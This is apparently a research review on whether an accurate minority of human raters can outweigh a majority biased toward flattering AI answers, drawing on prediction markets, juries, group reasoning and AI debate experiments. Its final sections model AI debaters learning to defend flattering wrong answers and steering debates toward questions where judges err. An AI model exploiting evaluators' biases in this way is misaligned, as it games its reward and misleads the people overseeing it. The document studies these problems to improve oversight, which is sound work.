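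The tie between markets and polls is also less certain, because the elite forecasters were not randomly assigned to them. Of the 107 active elite forecasters from the previous season, 85 chose the polls. Atanasov and colleagues think this gave the polls at most a small advantage.

#### Finding the elite

Poll scores predicted future performance better than market profits did. Among forecasters outside the elite, the correlation between a person's rank in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one large bet can decide someone's earnings. Profits were still good enough to identify the top performers. When the project moved the best traders and the best poll forecasters into the same elite poll, the two groups were about equally accurate.

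Even the better figure of 0.38 leaves a large role for luck, and it required seasons of more than 100 questions. Success on one or two predictions depends far more on luck than on skill, which may be why Blackwell and Pickford found no consistently good students.

### A market for a small group

Although markets and polls tied, the design of the market made a difference. In the third season, the project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to two kinds of market with the same 147 questions. In one, as in Iowa, people traded with each other. Its average Brier score was 0.245. The other scored 0.211 with a design by the economist Robin Hanson, in which people trade with a program that always offers to buy and sell. Such a program is an automated market maker. It sets the price of a "yes" contract that pays $100 at

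100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that people have bought, and b controls how hard it is to move the price. The project set b to 250. If a market opens at $50, buying 100 "yes" contracts raises the price to about $60 and costs about $5,500, just over half of the $10,000 in play money that each trader received at the start.

One confident person could therefore move the price noticeably without finding anyone who disagreed. In Iowa, by contrast, the marginal traders needed two opposing camps to trade with. Hanson's design had its largest advantage soon after a question opened and on questions with few traders, although the second pattern was weak.

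An automated market maker may also help when an organiser admits only the best traders. The tennis betting that Brown and Yang studied became less accurate when trades were only 15 to 18% less frequent. In the Overcoming Bias post *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, Hanson argues that a stock market only for elite speculators might need a subsidy, because they would have no unskilled traders to profit from. A market maker can provide that subsidy, since the organiser covers its losses.

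Hanson's main objection to elite-only markets is political, because whoever decides who qualifies might favour certain groups or protect insiders. Hanson is fairly comfortable with a private manager choosing forecasters for internal use, but would keep markets open where people distrust one another's motives. An AI company that picks the judges of its own products falls somewhere between these cases, since outsiders also rely on the verdict.

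### Laboratory markets with a known error

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what an asset is worth and can see who is wrong. Kluger and Wyatt (2004), in *Are Judgment Errors Reflected in Market Prices and Allocations?*, built a market around the Monty Hall problem. A player chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers to let the player switch. Switching wins two times out of three, but 70 to 80% of people stay with their first choice.

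In Kluger and Wyatt's experiment, groups of six people traded assets with and without the right to switch. The right doubles the chance of winning, so it should double the price. When everyone in a group misunderstood the problem, the prices were wrong. When two of the six understood it, competition between them was enough to bring prices close to the correct level. But Fehr and Tyran (2005) point out in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* that only a quarter of the groups had two such people.

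#### Buying without being able to sell

Accurate traders may be able to correct a price that is too low but not one that is too high. Fehr and Tyran illustrate this with an experiment by Ganguly, Kagel and Moser (2000), in which an asset paid 500 if a company succeeded and 50 if it failed. Traders knew how often such companies succeeded and saw a prediction from an analyst who was right 80% of the time.

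When only 15% of companies succeed, most of the companies that the analyst predicts will succeed actually fail. A prediction of success then means a 41% chance of success, which makes the asset worth about 235. Most traders ignored the low success rate and put the chance at about 80%, which implies a value of 410. Prices stayed much closer to 410 than to 235.

When 85% of companies succeeded and the analyst predicted failure, traders who ignored the success rate would have undervalued the asset instead of overvaluing it. They would have valued it at 140, when it was worth about 314. Prices ended much closer to the correct value than in the earlier case.

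Fehr and Tyran attribute the difference to the trading rules. Every trader had enough cash to buy all the assets in the market, so a few accurate traders could bid up a price that was too low. But each trader started with only two assets and could not sell borrowed ones (short selling). Once the accurate traders had sold their own assets, they could no longer push down a price that was too high. Similarly, to correct an overrated flattering answer, the twenty raters need a way to bet against it as well as a way to back the alternative.

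#### Forecasts with a built-in bias

In *The Effect of Forecast Bias on Market Behavior*, Ackert, Church and Zhang (1999) tested whether traders could correct a biased source. They ran 15 markets at a Canadian university, each with eight traders and twelve rounds. In every round, traders bought and sold an asset whose value averaged $1,200 in experimental money, with a standard deviation of $400. Before trading, they could pay $100 for a forecast of its value.

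In some markets the forecast was accurate to within about $30 in a typical round. In others, the experimenters added $200 or $400 to the forecast every round. They did not tell traders about this but announced the asset's real value after each round, so any trader could compare it with the forecast. The table subtracts the added amount from the forecast and gives the average gap between the final price and this corrected forecast, as a percentage of the corrected forecast. The experienced traders had taken part in an earlier market with the same bias.

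| Forecast | Inexperienced traders | Experienced traders |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| $200 too high | 18.9% | 5.1% |
| $400 too high | 27.3% | 26.6% |

With experience, traders corrected the $200 bias almost completely, but they never learned to correct the $400 bias, even though subtracting 400 is no harder than subtracting 200. They mostly disregarded the more inflated forecast, and prices were usually closer to the asset's long-run average of $1,200 than to the corrected forecast. Only about four of the eight traders bought the forecast in a typical round, compared with six in the other markets, and many called it inaccurate. Experienced traders who bought it earned less than those who did not.

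There were only two experienced markets for each level of bias, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, anyone who had noticed the constant $400 error could have profited from it, but too few did. Frequent resolutions and a reward for accuracy do not guarantee that an accurate minority will emerge.

#### Planted insiders

In *An Exploration of Market Efficiency and the Marginal Trader Hypothesis*, McManus and Blackwell (2011) created an accurate minority by telling some traders about an asset's true value. Prices only sometimes moved toward that value, and not far enough. The experiment had just three sessions of six or twelve people, so it is weak evidence against the marginal-trader argument.

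Larger experiments show that a market's features affect how well it combines traders' information. Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder reported in 1988 that laboratory markets could combine pieces of information held by different traders. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) repeated the study with a larger sample and largely failed to reproduce its main results, but found that markets with a different set of features combined information well. In another experiment, Choo and Kaplan found that prices combined the available information well even when individual traders remained uninformed, so a price can be more accurate than the beliefs of most people who trade at it.

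### Traders paid to distort prices

Some traders may want the price to be wrong. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, offered some participants a bonus for pushing prices up. Prices in these markets were no less accurate than in markets without the bonus. The other traders expected inflated offers and adjusted the prices they were willing to trade at.

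*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a mathematical model in which manipulation can even make prices more accurate. Traders allow for the average distortion they expect, so it doesn't affect the price. Distortion they can't predict creates opportunities for profit, which give more people a reason to become informed. The argument assumes that people have enough money to take those opportunities.

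In a later experiment, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*) found that well-funded manipulators could destroy a market's ability to combine information and mislead people who relied on its prices. This result is compatible with the earlier one if the outcome depends on whether the informed traders can match the manipulators' money.

In Choo, Kaplan and Zultan's *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (2021), participants made decisions as managers who could consult a market. Merely suspecting manipulation led them to distrust accurate prices and make worse decisions. An accurate minority can therefore correct the market price and still fail to influence the person who acts on it.

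### When accurate people follow the others

Most of these laboratory markets rewarded people for trading against others' mistakes, but Fehr and Tyran also studied a game that rewarded people for following them. Four players acted as firms and repeatedly chose prices, and each player's best price rose with the average price of the other three. Halfway through, the experimenters cut the amount of money in the game by two-thirds. The average price at equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing their own price, fell from 18 to 6. Nobody was poorer at the new equilibrium, since prices had fallen by the same proportion as the money.

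Some groups saw their possible earnings in real terms, adjusted for the price level, and moved to the new equilibrium fairly quickly. Others saw unadjusted amounts, which look more attractive when prices are high. These groups took much longer to reach it and lost roughly half of their income in the meantime.

Players adjusted quickly, even with the unadjusted amounts, when they played against three computers that they knew would respond optimally, so confusion wasn't the main reason prices stayed high. Against other people, they kept their prices high because they expected the others to do so. A bonus for matching the majority could likewise sustain a verdict that few raters believe.

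Another version of the game had a good equilibrium and a bad one. Players who saw unadjusted amounts drifted towards the bad one. Several understood the problem and tried to lead their groups out of it by setting very low prices for several rounds. They lost money doing this and eventually gave up.

Fehr and Tyran (2008), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, compared two pricing games with the same real payoffs. The games differed only in whether a player's best price rose or fell as the others raised theirs. If one of the four players is fully rational and the other three expect the last round's average to continue, the group should in theory take 11 rounds to reach the new equilibrium when the best price rises with the others' prices, but only 2 when it falls.

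As predicted, adjustment was faster when it paid to offset others' choices. It was almost immediate, and about 70% of players went straight to the new equilibrium price. Players were also about twice as likely as in the other version to expect the group to reach it at once. Fehr and Tyran suggest that people think harder then because a mistake costs more when the best choice is far from what everyone else is doing. If so, incentives can affect both how many people are accurate and how much influence accurate people have.

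Following others can also be profitable in markets where people hope to resell an asset before its final value matters. In a series of experiments, traders knew the expected value of an asset that lasted 15 rounds, but prices rose far above that value before collapsing. Some people bought at prices they knew were too high because they expected to resell at even higher prices. Fehr and Tyran report that prices stayed close to the expected value when at least a third of the traders had been through two earlier crashes, and that allowing short selling also brought the average price close to it.

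### Real money and play money

If stakes give accurate people influence, it matters whether the money has to be real. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?*, compared a real-money market with a play-money one over the 2003–2004 American football season and found them equally accurate. According to Siemroth, entries that copied the two markets' prices in a contest for individual forecasters on the same sport finished 6th and 8th out of almost 2,000.

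Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects offset each other. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but a person may have a lot of money for reasons unrelated to forecasting. In a play-money market where everyone starts equal, people can become rich only by trading well.

Football may be an easy case, because fans follow it closely without being paid. In *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets*, Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets for events outside sport.

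A more recent comparison favours play money again. Hypermind (2026), a company that runs a play-money market, reports that its forecasts were about as accurate as those of Polymarket and Kalshi. Its analysis covers 1,141 markets over 12 years. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money and cannot get more when it runs out, so poor forecasters lose influence and good ones gain it. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its market involves some real money because the best traders share cash prizes. But the prizes for all these markets came to only €72,000, or about €63 per market.

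Small rewards therefore seem to be enough in some settings, if influence depends on past accuracy. In the Good Judgment Project, active participants received a gift certificate of $150 to $250 per season regardless of how well they forecast. The top 2% also received a title, an invitation to the elite group and, after some seasons, a trip to a workshop.

### Scoring judges without a known answer

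In all these experiments, the organiser could pay or score people against a correct answer, which often came quickly. Half of the tournament questions closed within 82 days, and the traders in Ackert and colleagues' markets learned the asset's value after each four-minute round. People who judge AI systems often have no such answer to be scored against.

Check questions can partly substitute for forecasting questions, and a rater can answer twenty in an afternoon instead of waiting months for events to happen. But they are useful only if raters who are accurate on them are also accurate on other questions. The 2019 proposal for "superjudges" depends on the same assumption. The tournament supports it only within one kind of task, because its elite forecasters qualified on questions about world events and then answered more questions about world events.

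## Experiments on juries and discussion groups

Accurate judges can correct a biased majority without money or extra votes if they can persuade the others. Juries are good for studying how often this happens, because every juror has one vote and nobody earns more for being right. Jurors in the minority can only argue or hold out.

### How often the first majority wins

In the 1950s, the American researchers Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and reconstructed how each jury had first voted. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies, reports that the side with the most votes on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that deliberation made little difference.

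Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2003) collected newer data from 382 felony trials in four parts of the United States for *The Hung Jury*. Of the 89 juries that began with a strong majority for conviction, 11 acquitted, and of the 71 that began with a strong majority for acquittal, 3 convicted. The minority therefore won in 14 of 160 cases, or about 9%, a rate similar to that in the 1950s.

These figures probably understate how often jurors persuade each other, because much of the persuading happens before the first vote. Only about two in ten jurors in the newer study said their jury had voted at the start, and four in ten said it had waited until the middle of deliberations or later. A minority that won people over in the first hour would appear in the data as a majority. The figures also don't show how many of the losing minorities were right, because usually no one can find out whether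 a verdict was correct.

In mock juries, researchers can ask for each person's opinion before anyone speaks. Devine and colleagues combined the results of many such studies with those of a few studies of real juries. The table gives their figures for juries of six.

| Opinions before discussion | Juries | Majority won | Minority won | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for conviction, 1 for acquittal | 164 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
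| 4 for conviction, 2 for acquittal | 365 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 4 for acquittal, 2 for conviction | 344 | 79% | 3% | 17% |
| 5 for acquittal, 1 for conviction | 193 | 92% | 1% | 7% |

A second dissenter made a large difference when the minority favoured acquittal. In juries of twelve, minorities of one to three people never won in 108 cases, although they prevented a verdict in 27. The 100 raters split eighty to twenty, which is about the same as ten to two on a jury, so these results are discouraging for the minority. But mock juries typically had only about 30 minutes to decide.

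### The advantage of arguing for acquittal

The table also shows that two people arguing for acquittal did much better than two arguing for conviction. The psychologists Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr had found the same asymmetry in 1988 when they combined 12 earlier studies. A two-thirds majority for acquittal won 94% of the time, while a two-thirds majority for conviction won 67%.

The standard of proof probably explains why jurors who favour acquittal have an advantage. They have to raise only one reasonable doubt, while jurors who favour conviction have to answer every doubt raised. When MacCoun and Kerr told some mock juries in their own experiment to decide on the balance of the evidence instead, the advantage disappeared.

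It is less clear whether real juries are lenient in this way. Evenly split mock juries of six convicted only 15% of the time. In two studies of real juries, those that were evenly split convicted in 5 of 10 cases and in 17 of 24. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, acknowledge that several field studies found no leniency, or even the opposite, but suspect that the way researchers coded the data biased those results. In the trials that Hans and colleagues studied, minorities for acquittal won more often than minorities for conviction (12% versus 4%), but the difference could be due to chance.

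A standard of proof works somewhat like an influence weight, but it favours an answer instead of a person. If the 100 raters could approve an AI answer only when no reasonable doubt remained about its accuracy, the twenty accurate raters could block the flattering answer by establishing a reasonable doubt about it. The same rule would also let a confused minority block good answers.

### Problems with a demonstrable answer

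Jurors can rarely prove each other wrong. In a mathematical problem, by contrast, someone who has the solution can show the others why it works. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis called an answer demonstrable if a group's members can establish that it is correct within a system of reasoning they share. They set out four conditions:

1. The members accept the same system, such as arithmetic.
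2. They have enough information to solve the problem.
3. Those who are wrong know enough to recognise the correct solution when someone proposes it.
4. Those who are right have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Motivation can fail even in a capable group. Nate Meikle, who studies demonstrability in workplace teams, says in the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022) that people may want the right answer but want to please their boss more.

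Laughlin distinguished two patterns in how groups reach correct answers. Under "truth wins", one correct member is enough to persuade the whole group. Under "truth-supported wins", a correct member needs at least one other person who already agrees or is quickly persuaded. "Truth wins" is typical of problems with a short, clear proof, while "truth-supported wins" is typical of vocabulary or general knowledge questions, where a lone member may be unable to prove the answer.

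The difference matters a great deal to a minority of 20%. Suppose an organiser randomly divides the 100 raters into 20 groups of five to discuss a question that only the 20 accurate raters answer correctly. On average, about 14 groups will include at least one accurate rater, 5 will include at least two, and only 1 will include three or more. If truth wins, about 14 groups will choose the correct answer, and a vote among the groups will reverse the original result. If truth needs support, only about 5 groups will choose it, hardly better than the 20% of raters who were right before the discussion. If each group follows its majority, only about 1 group will choose it, which is worse than before the discussion.

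Groups have done much better than individuals on some logic puzzles. In a well-known puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, 10 to 20% of people find the answer alone. In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 70 to 80% found it after discussing the puzzle in small groups.

On harder problems, a correct answer may need a second supporter before a group accepts it. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, asked people to work out a hidden rule from examples, either alone or in groups of four. They compared each group with four people who had worked separately. The groups found the correct rule about as often as the second-best of the four individuals, as would be expected if a correct answer needed that support. But they were as good as the best individual at avoiding rules that did not fit the evidence. Groups may therefore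 find it easier to reject an error than to recognise the truth, which would help the twenty if they only had to point out a mistake.

Discussion can also lead a group to the wrong answer when most of its members started with the right one. Collins's *Group deliberation* describes a 1938 experiment by the psychologist Robert Thorndike in which groups where most members already knew the right answer chose it 79% of the time and chose wrongly the other 21%.

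### Argument and confidence

A correct person might win a discussion by giving good arguments or just by sounding sure. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate these explanations. They first tested people without any discussion. In Paris, 42 students answered three short mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers. One problem was to find the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. (The answer is 5 cents, not 10.) The students then read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no indication of how confident its writer had been.

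After reading an argument for the other answer, students switched from wrong to right in 18 of 40 cases and from right to wrong in none of 35.

The next experiment used a logic problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

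Of 166 people online who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed their minds after reading one argument, and 62 of them could then explain the correct answer themselves. None of the 19 people who had understood the problem changed their minds. People who had been very sure of the wrong answer were no less likely to switch than people who had been less sure.

Trouche and colleagues also tested whether the argument persuaded people merely because it sounded good. They changed the problem so that the argument no longer applied, and only 1 of 26 people accepted it.

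Finally, they had students in Switzerland solve the Linda problem alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 of the 12 groups where someone had solved it alone, the whole group adopted the solution. The other group rejected a correct member's answer on the defensible ground that "married" and "not married" may not cover every case, such as widowers. In 5 of the 11 successful groups, a single person had persuaded others who all agreed on the wrong answer, and in 4 the most confident member had been wrong. More than half of the students in the successful groups could later solve two new versions of the problem, so they had not just given in.

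#### When confidence wins

The same team repeated the group experiment with 10-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member got the right answer. On a third, about how much a stamp collector made from a series of trades, only 8 of 13 such groups did, and being right no longer predicted whose answer would prevail any better than being confident did. The children who had solved it had done so for the right reasons. Trouche and colleagues suggest that they found it hard to contradict a confident classmate who gave an intuitive answer.

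Adults can have the same difficulty. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. The pairs gave the more confident person's answer in all 24 cases where that person was right, but also in 7 of the 12 where that person was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that one reason is that people who were the only ones with the right answer often kept it to themselves if they were not very confident.

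People have few arguments to offer when they discuss questions of perception or general knowledge. Weighting each person's answer by their confidence reproduces the result of these discussions quite well. Discussion then gives an accurate minority extra influence only if its members are also more confident than the majority.

Some problems have a correct answer that most people cannot recognise even after someone explains it. In a base-rate problem, for example, people must allow for how common something is. People who read arguments for both sides of such a problem were no more likely to move towards the correct answer than away from it. Traders made a similar mistake in the laboratory market where they ignored how rarely companies succeeded. Experts took a long time to agree on some of these problems, so it is unsurprising that a short argument did not persuade other people.

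### Facts that nobody mentions

A group can also fail because the decisive facts never come up. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and a rival had four. In some groups, each student knew all four of the rival's good points but only two of the best candidate's, and each knew a different two. Each student therefore began by thinking the rival was ahead by four to two, although together they knew enough to put the best candidate ahead by eight to four. Psychologists call this distribution of information a hidden profile.

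When every student had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate, but fewer than a quarter did when the facts were divided among the students. Those students mostly discussed the facts they all already knew, which supported the candidate they had all preferred beforehand.

This result has held up well. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles and found that groups whose information was divided among their members were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. *Quality of group decisions by board members* cites the same analysis to report that groups tend to stay with the option that most members preferred before the discussion.

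The 100 raters all see the same two answers, so they share more of the facts than the students did. But one rater may recognise a false date while another looks up a source, and a group that begins by comparing preferences may never hear about either. Asking raters to list the errors they have found before they say which answer they prefer would be an easy precaution.

Another remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, although their members had more personal friction. The benefit may be smaller when the facts are more deeply hidden.

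### Conformity and consistent minorities

People sometimes go along with a majority that they believe is wrong. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same, obviously wrong answer. The participants repeated it about a third of the time. When just one actor gave the right answer, most of this effect disappeared.

In 1969, Serge Moscovici and colleagues reversed the experiment by making the actors the minority. Groups of four real participants and two actors named the colours of a series of blue slides. When the actors called every slide green, the participants answered "green" 8.4% of the time, compared with 0.25% in groups without actors. When the actors said "green" only two-thirds of the time, the participants said it 1.25% of the time.

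A minority that sticks to its answer can therefore have some influence, but much less than Asch's majorities had. The actors were wrong, since the slides were blue. Consistency helps a minority whether or not the minority is accurate, so an organiser cannot treat consistency as a sign of accuracy.

It is hard to tell how much of the majority's success on juries comes from conformity, because a larger side can also think of more arguments. In 1984, Stasser and colleagues tested this with mock juries that began with a two-thirds majority. They had two members of the majority argue for the other side, and jurors' opinions then followed the number of arguments for each verdict rather than the number of people who had first favoured it. But in a 1986 study of juries deciding three charges, Tanford and Penrod found that the content of the discussion mattered most for the first charge. They thought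 pressure from the majority decided the later ones.

### Unanimity, secret ballots and written reasons

A rule that requires unanimity prevents the majority from ignoring the minority. Juries that need only a majority of, say, ten to two tend to stop talking once they have it, and Hans and colleagues note that they examine the evidence less thoroughly. In the 1950s data, the two American states that allowed such verdicts had about half as many hung juries as the others. (The US Supreme Court has required unanimity for serious crimes in every state since 2020.)

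But a unanimity rule lets a minority block a verdict without letting it choose one. In the newer trials, 19 of the 42 hung juries with a known final vote had only one or two holdouts. The rule protects these holdouts equally well whether they are right or wrong. Kalven and Zeisel also found that lone holdouts rarely start out alone and seem to need "companionship at the beginning of the deliberations".

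A group that cannot agree may be more useful in rating AI answers than in a courtroom, because the organiser can send an expert only the questions on which raters still disagree after discussion.

Kameda and Sugimori (1995) found that dissenters hold out better if they meet each other first. They gave mock juries of six a case in which four members favoured the death penalty and two did not. Juries that met as a whole usually chose the death penalty. Other juries first split into two groups of three, with both dissenters in the same group. None of these juries chose the death penalty, and most deadlocked. Here too, the procedure did not depend on which side was right.

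Kerr and MacCoun found in 1985 that secret ballots did not change verdicts in clear cases. In close cases, secret ballots led to more hung juries among groups of six but fewer among groups of twelve.

The evidence for having everyone vote at the same time is better. When evenly split mock juries voted one by one, they acquitted 75% of the time if those who favoured acquittal voted first, and 61% if those who favoured conviction did. When everyone voted at once, they acquitted 69% of the time. Simultaneous voting thus removes the advantage of voting first, but it doesn't improve either side's arguments.

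Written reasons are more promising because, in the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, they helped people who were right and did almost nothing for people who were wrong. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the correct answer to a counterintuitive problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. Telling the eighty that twenty people disagree is therefore unlikely to be enough.

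Suppose each of the eighty reads one argument from the twenty before voting. The correct answer wins if more than 30 of them (37.5%) switch. In the four experiments where people with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, between 39 and 49% switched. At those rates, the vote would go from 80–20 against the correct answer to between 51–49 and 60–40 in its favour, if none of the twenty switched the other way.

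An accurate minority can correct the majority by argument only if the majority wants the accurate answer and can recognise the better argument. One sentence may be enough to show that the flattering answer contains a mistake in arithmetic, but if it makes a false medical claim, the majority may not know enough to tell a sound objection from a merely plausible one, and a wrong minority could persuade them just as easily.

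## Experiments on AI debate and its judges

Jurors both come up with the arguments and vote on the verdict. In AI debate, AI systems make the arguments and judges only decide. If a flattering answer contains an error, the accurate judges no longer have to explain it to the others, because one of the debaters has a reason to do so. That reason weakens if most judges prefer the flattery.

### What a debater earns by exposing an error

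Refuting an opponent's false claim is the closest thing in a debate to arbitrage, in which a trader profits by betting against a wrong price. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. One player tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. Both can point to parts of the picture, and at the end each can reveal a single pixel, the only evidence that cannot be a lie. In informal play, the honest player usually won by narrowing the dispute to smaller and smaller areas until one pixel could settle it.

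Most debates have nothing like that pixel. A trader with a correct forecast gets paid when the event happens, whatever the other traders believe, but a debater wins only when the judge agrees. If no argument will shift the judge's bias, debaters gain nothing by trying to correct it and do best by exploiting it, much as clever players in the guessing game did best by following a careless majority.

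### Training with a mixed pool of judges

Suppose an organiser trains debaters on questions with a flattering wrong answer and sends each debate to one of the 100 raters at random. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1. The twenty accurate raters are right 90% of the time, and the other eighty always choose the flattering answer, whatever the debaters say. The debater who defends the correct answer wins 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, so their average reward is 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64.

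If the eighty biased judges are right 35% of the time, the debater defending the correct answer wins 46% of debates and its average reward is only −0.08. But training favours whichever strategy earns more, even by a little, so a debater that can choose its side still learns to defend the flattering answer. The twenty accurate judges decide the cases they hear and have no influence on the rest. Defending the correct answer becomes the better choice only if the debater persuades the eighty at least 40% of the time.

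The organiser could also let a better panel rehear some debates. A panel of five drawn from the twenty, deciding by majority, would be right 99% of the time if its members err independently. The table shows how often the correct side wins if the panel rehears a random share of debates and its verdict replaces the first one.

| Share of debates reheard | If the eighty are always wrong | If the eighty are right 35% of the time |
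|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 46% |
| 10% | 26% | 51% |
| 25% | 38% | 59% |
| 40% | 50% | 67% |

The panel can correct a mildly biased majority by hearing a modest number of appeals, but when the bias is strong, it must rehear about 39% of debates. Letting only the losing debater appeal, with a penalty if the appeal fails, would reduce this to about 32%, because a debater with the correct answer has more reason to expect the panel's support.

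The panel can rehear fewer debates if each appeal counts for more in training. If it rehears only 10% of debates but each of those counts about six times as much, defending the correct answer earns as much reward on average as defending the biased majority's answer. This works only if debaters cannot tell which debates the panel will rehear. The organiser also has to know who belongs on the panel, and none of the experiments described below tested appeals of this kind.

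### The threshold conjecture and superjudges

In this example, a small change in the judges' accuracy reverses what debaters learn. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell similarly conjectured that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it, and so works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below. They called this only an intuition. The threshold might vary so widely between questions that even strong judges would be inadequate for many, and nobody knew whether people were above or below it.

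They hoped to find, train or assemble superjudges who were clearly above it. They suggested looking for good judges by comparing people's verdicts with those of other judges, experts, or people who had more time to think. Comparing verdicts with those of other judges would fail if most judges shared a bias.

Irving and Askell also separated skill at judging arguments from knowledge of the subject. They thought the ability to evaluate an argument might carry over from one field to another, even though expertise often does not.

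An informal trial of theirs shows that a judge can fail because of a simple misunderstanding rather than bias. Two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout.

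### Allowing for systematic human error

Irving returned to the problem in a 2025 analysis for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The analysis assumes that people answer at most a share ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. The aim is to accept only arguments that would still hold with that many errors, whichever answers were wrong.

The proposed rule makes one debater look for weak points in the other's argument. An AI system called Alice argues that a statement is true, and another called Bob tries to refute it. Their debate ends in smaller questions that a person answers. Bob may replace the person's answers with any he likes on a set of questions he chooses, provided the set makes up no more than a fraction ε of all questions. If Alice's case depends on one answer, Bob can replace it and win. Alice therefore needs several arguments for the same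 conclusion, so that defeating them all would exceed Bob's limit.

The limit is meaningful only for a specified set of questions. People may misjudge only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win could steer almost every debate into that 1%. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore does not make debate safe. The eighty raters have the same weakness if they judge most questions competently but a debater can turn any question into an opportunity for flattery.

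Bob's set of questions is also far too large to write down. The analysis suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy, one question at a time, whether to reject the person's answer. The organiser resets the copy after each question and tests it on a sample of questions to make sure it doesn't reject too many answers. But the copy would have to work out much of the debate in advance, which could be very hard.

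One reader of the analysis also objected that the questions relevant to a particular claim may be so small a share of the total that Bob could replace all their answers and make a true claim lose. Another asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would show how often ordinary judges go wrong. An accurate panel could therefore help measure ε even if it heard very few cases.

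### Human judges with strong prior beliefs

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises early experiments on debate, which had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Debate worked better in studies from 2023 and 2024 in which the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges in one of these studies reached 88% accuracy. The advantage shrank when judges could read the text, so some of it probably came from the quotations. Another 2024 study used weak AI models as judges in mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains.

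Rahman and colleagues tested judges who already had opinions about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether factual claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In others, known as consultancy, one copy argued for a single answer, which was right about half the time. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the sessions.

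| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger among mainstream judges, but mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, so the sceptics were not a biased majority on these claims, whatever they thought about COVID-19 in general.

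Debate was less likely to correct judges who were confident in a wrong answer. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, 62% of those with low confidence switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 33% of those with high confidence. In the experiments on the Linda problem, by contrast, confident people were just as willing to switch as less confident people. Unlike most claims about masks or vaccines, the Linda problem has a short proof.

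The experiment could not identify superjudges because people judged about nine debates on average, and over that many, luck alone moves a typical judge's score by about 15 points.

AI debaters also have beliefs of a kind, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that they tend to be more persuasive when they argue for them. This would help judges reach the truth only where the debaters' beliefs were correct. The judge in the study was an AI model, and its own prior beliefs also had a significant influence on subjective questions.

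### Searching for good judges

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) wanted to learn from the most successful human judges and use their methods to improve AI training. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants could question GPT-3.5, which on its own was right about 75% of the time. Half the participants first read an argument for each answer, in effect a one-round debate.

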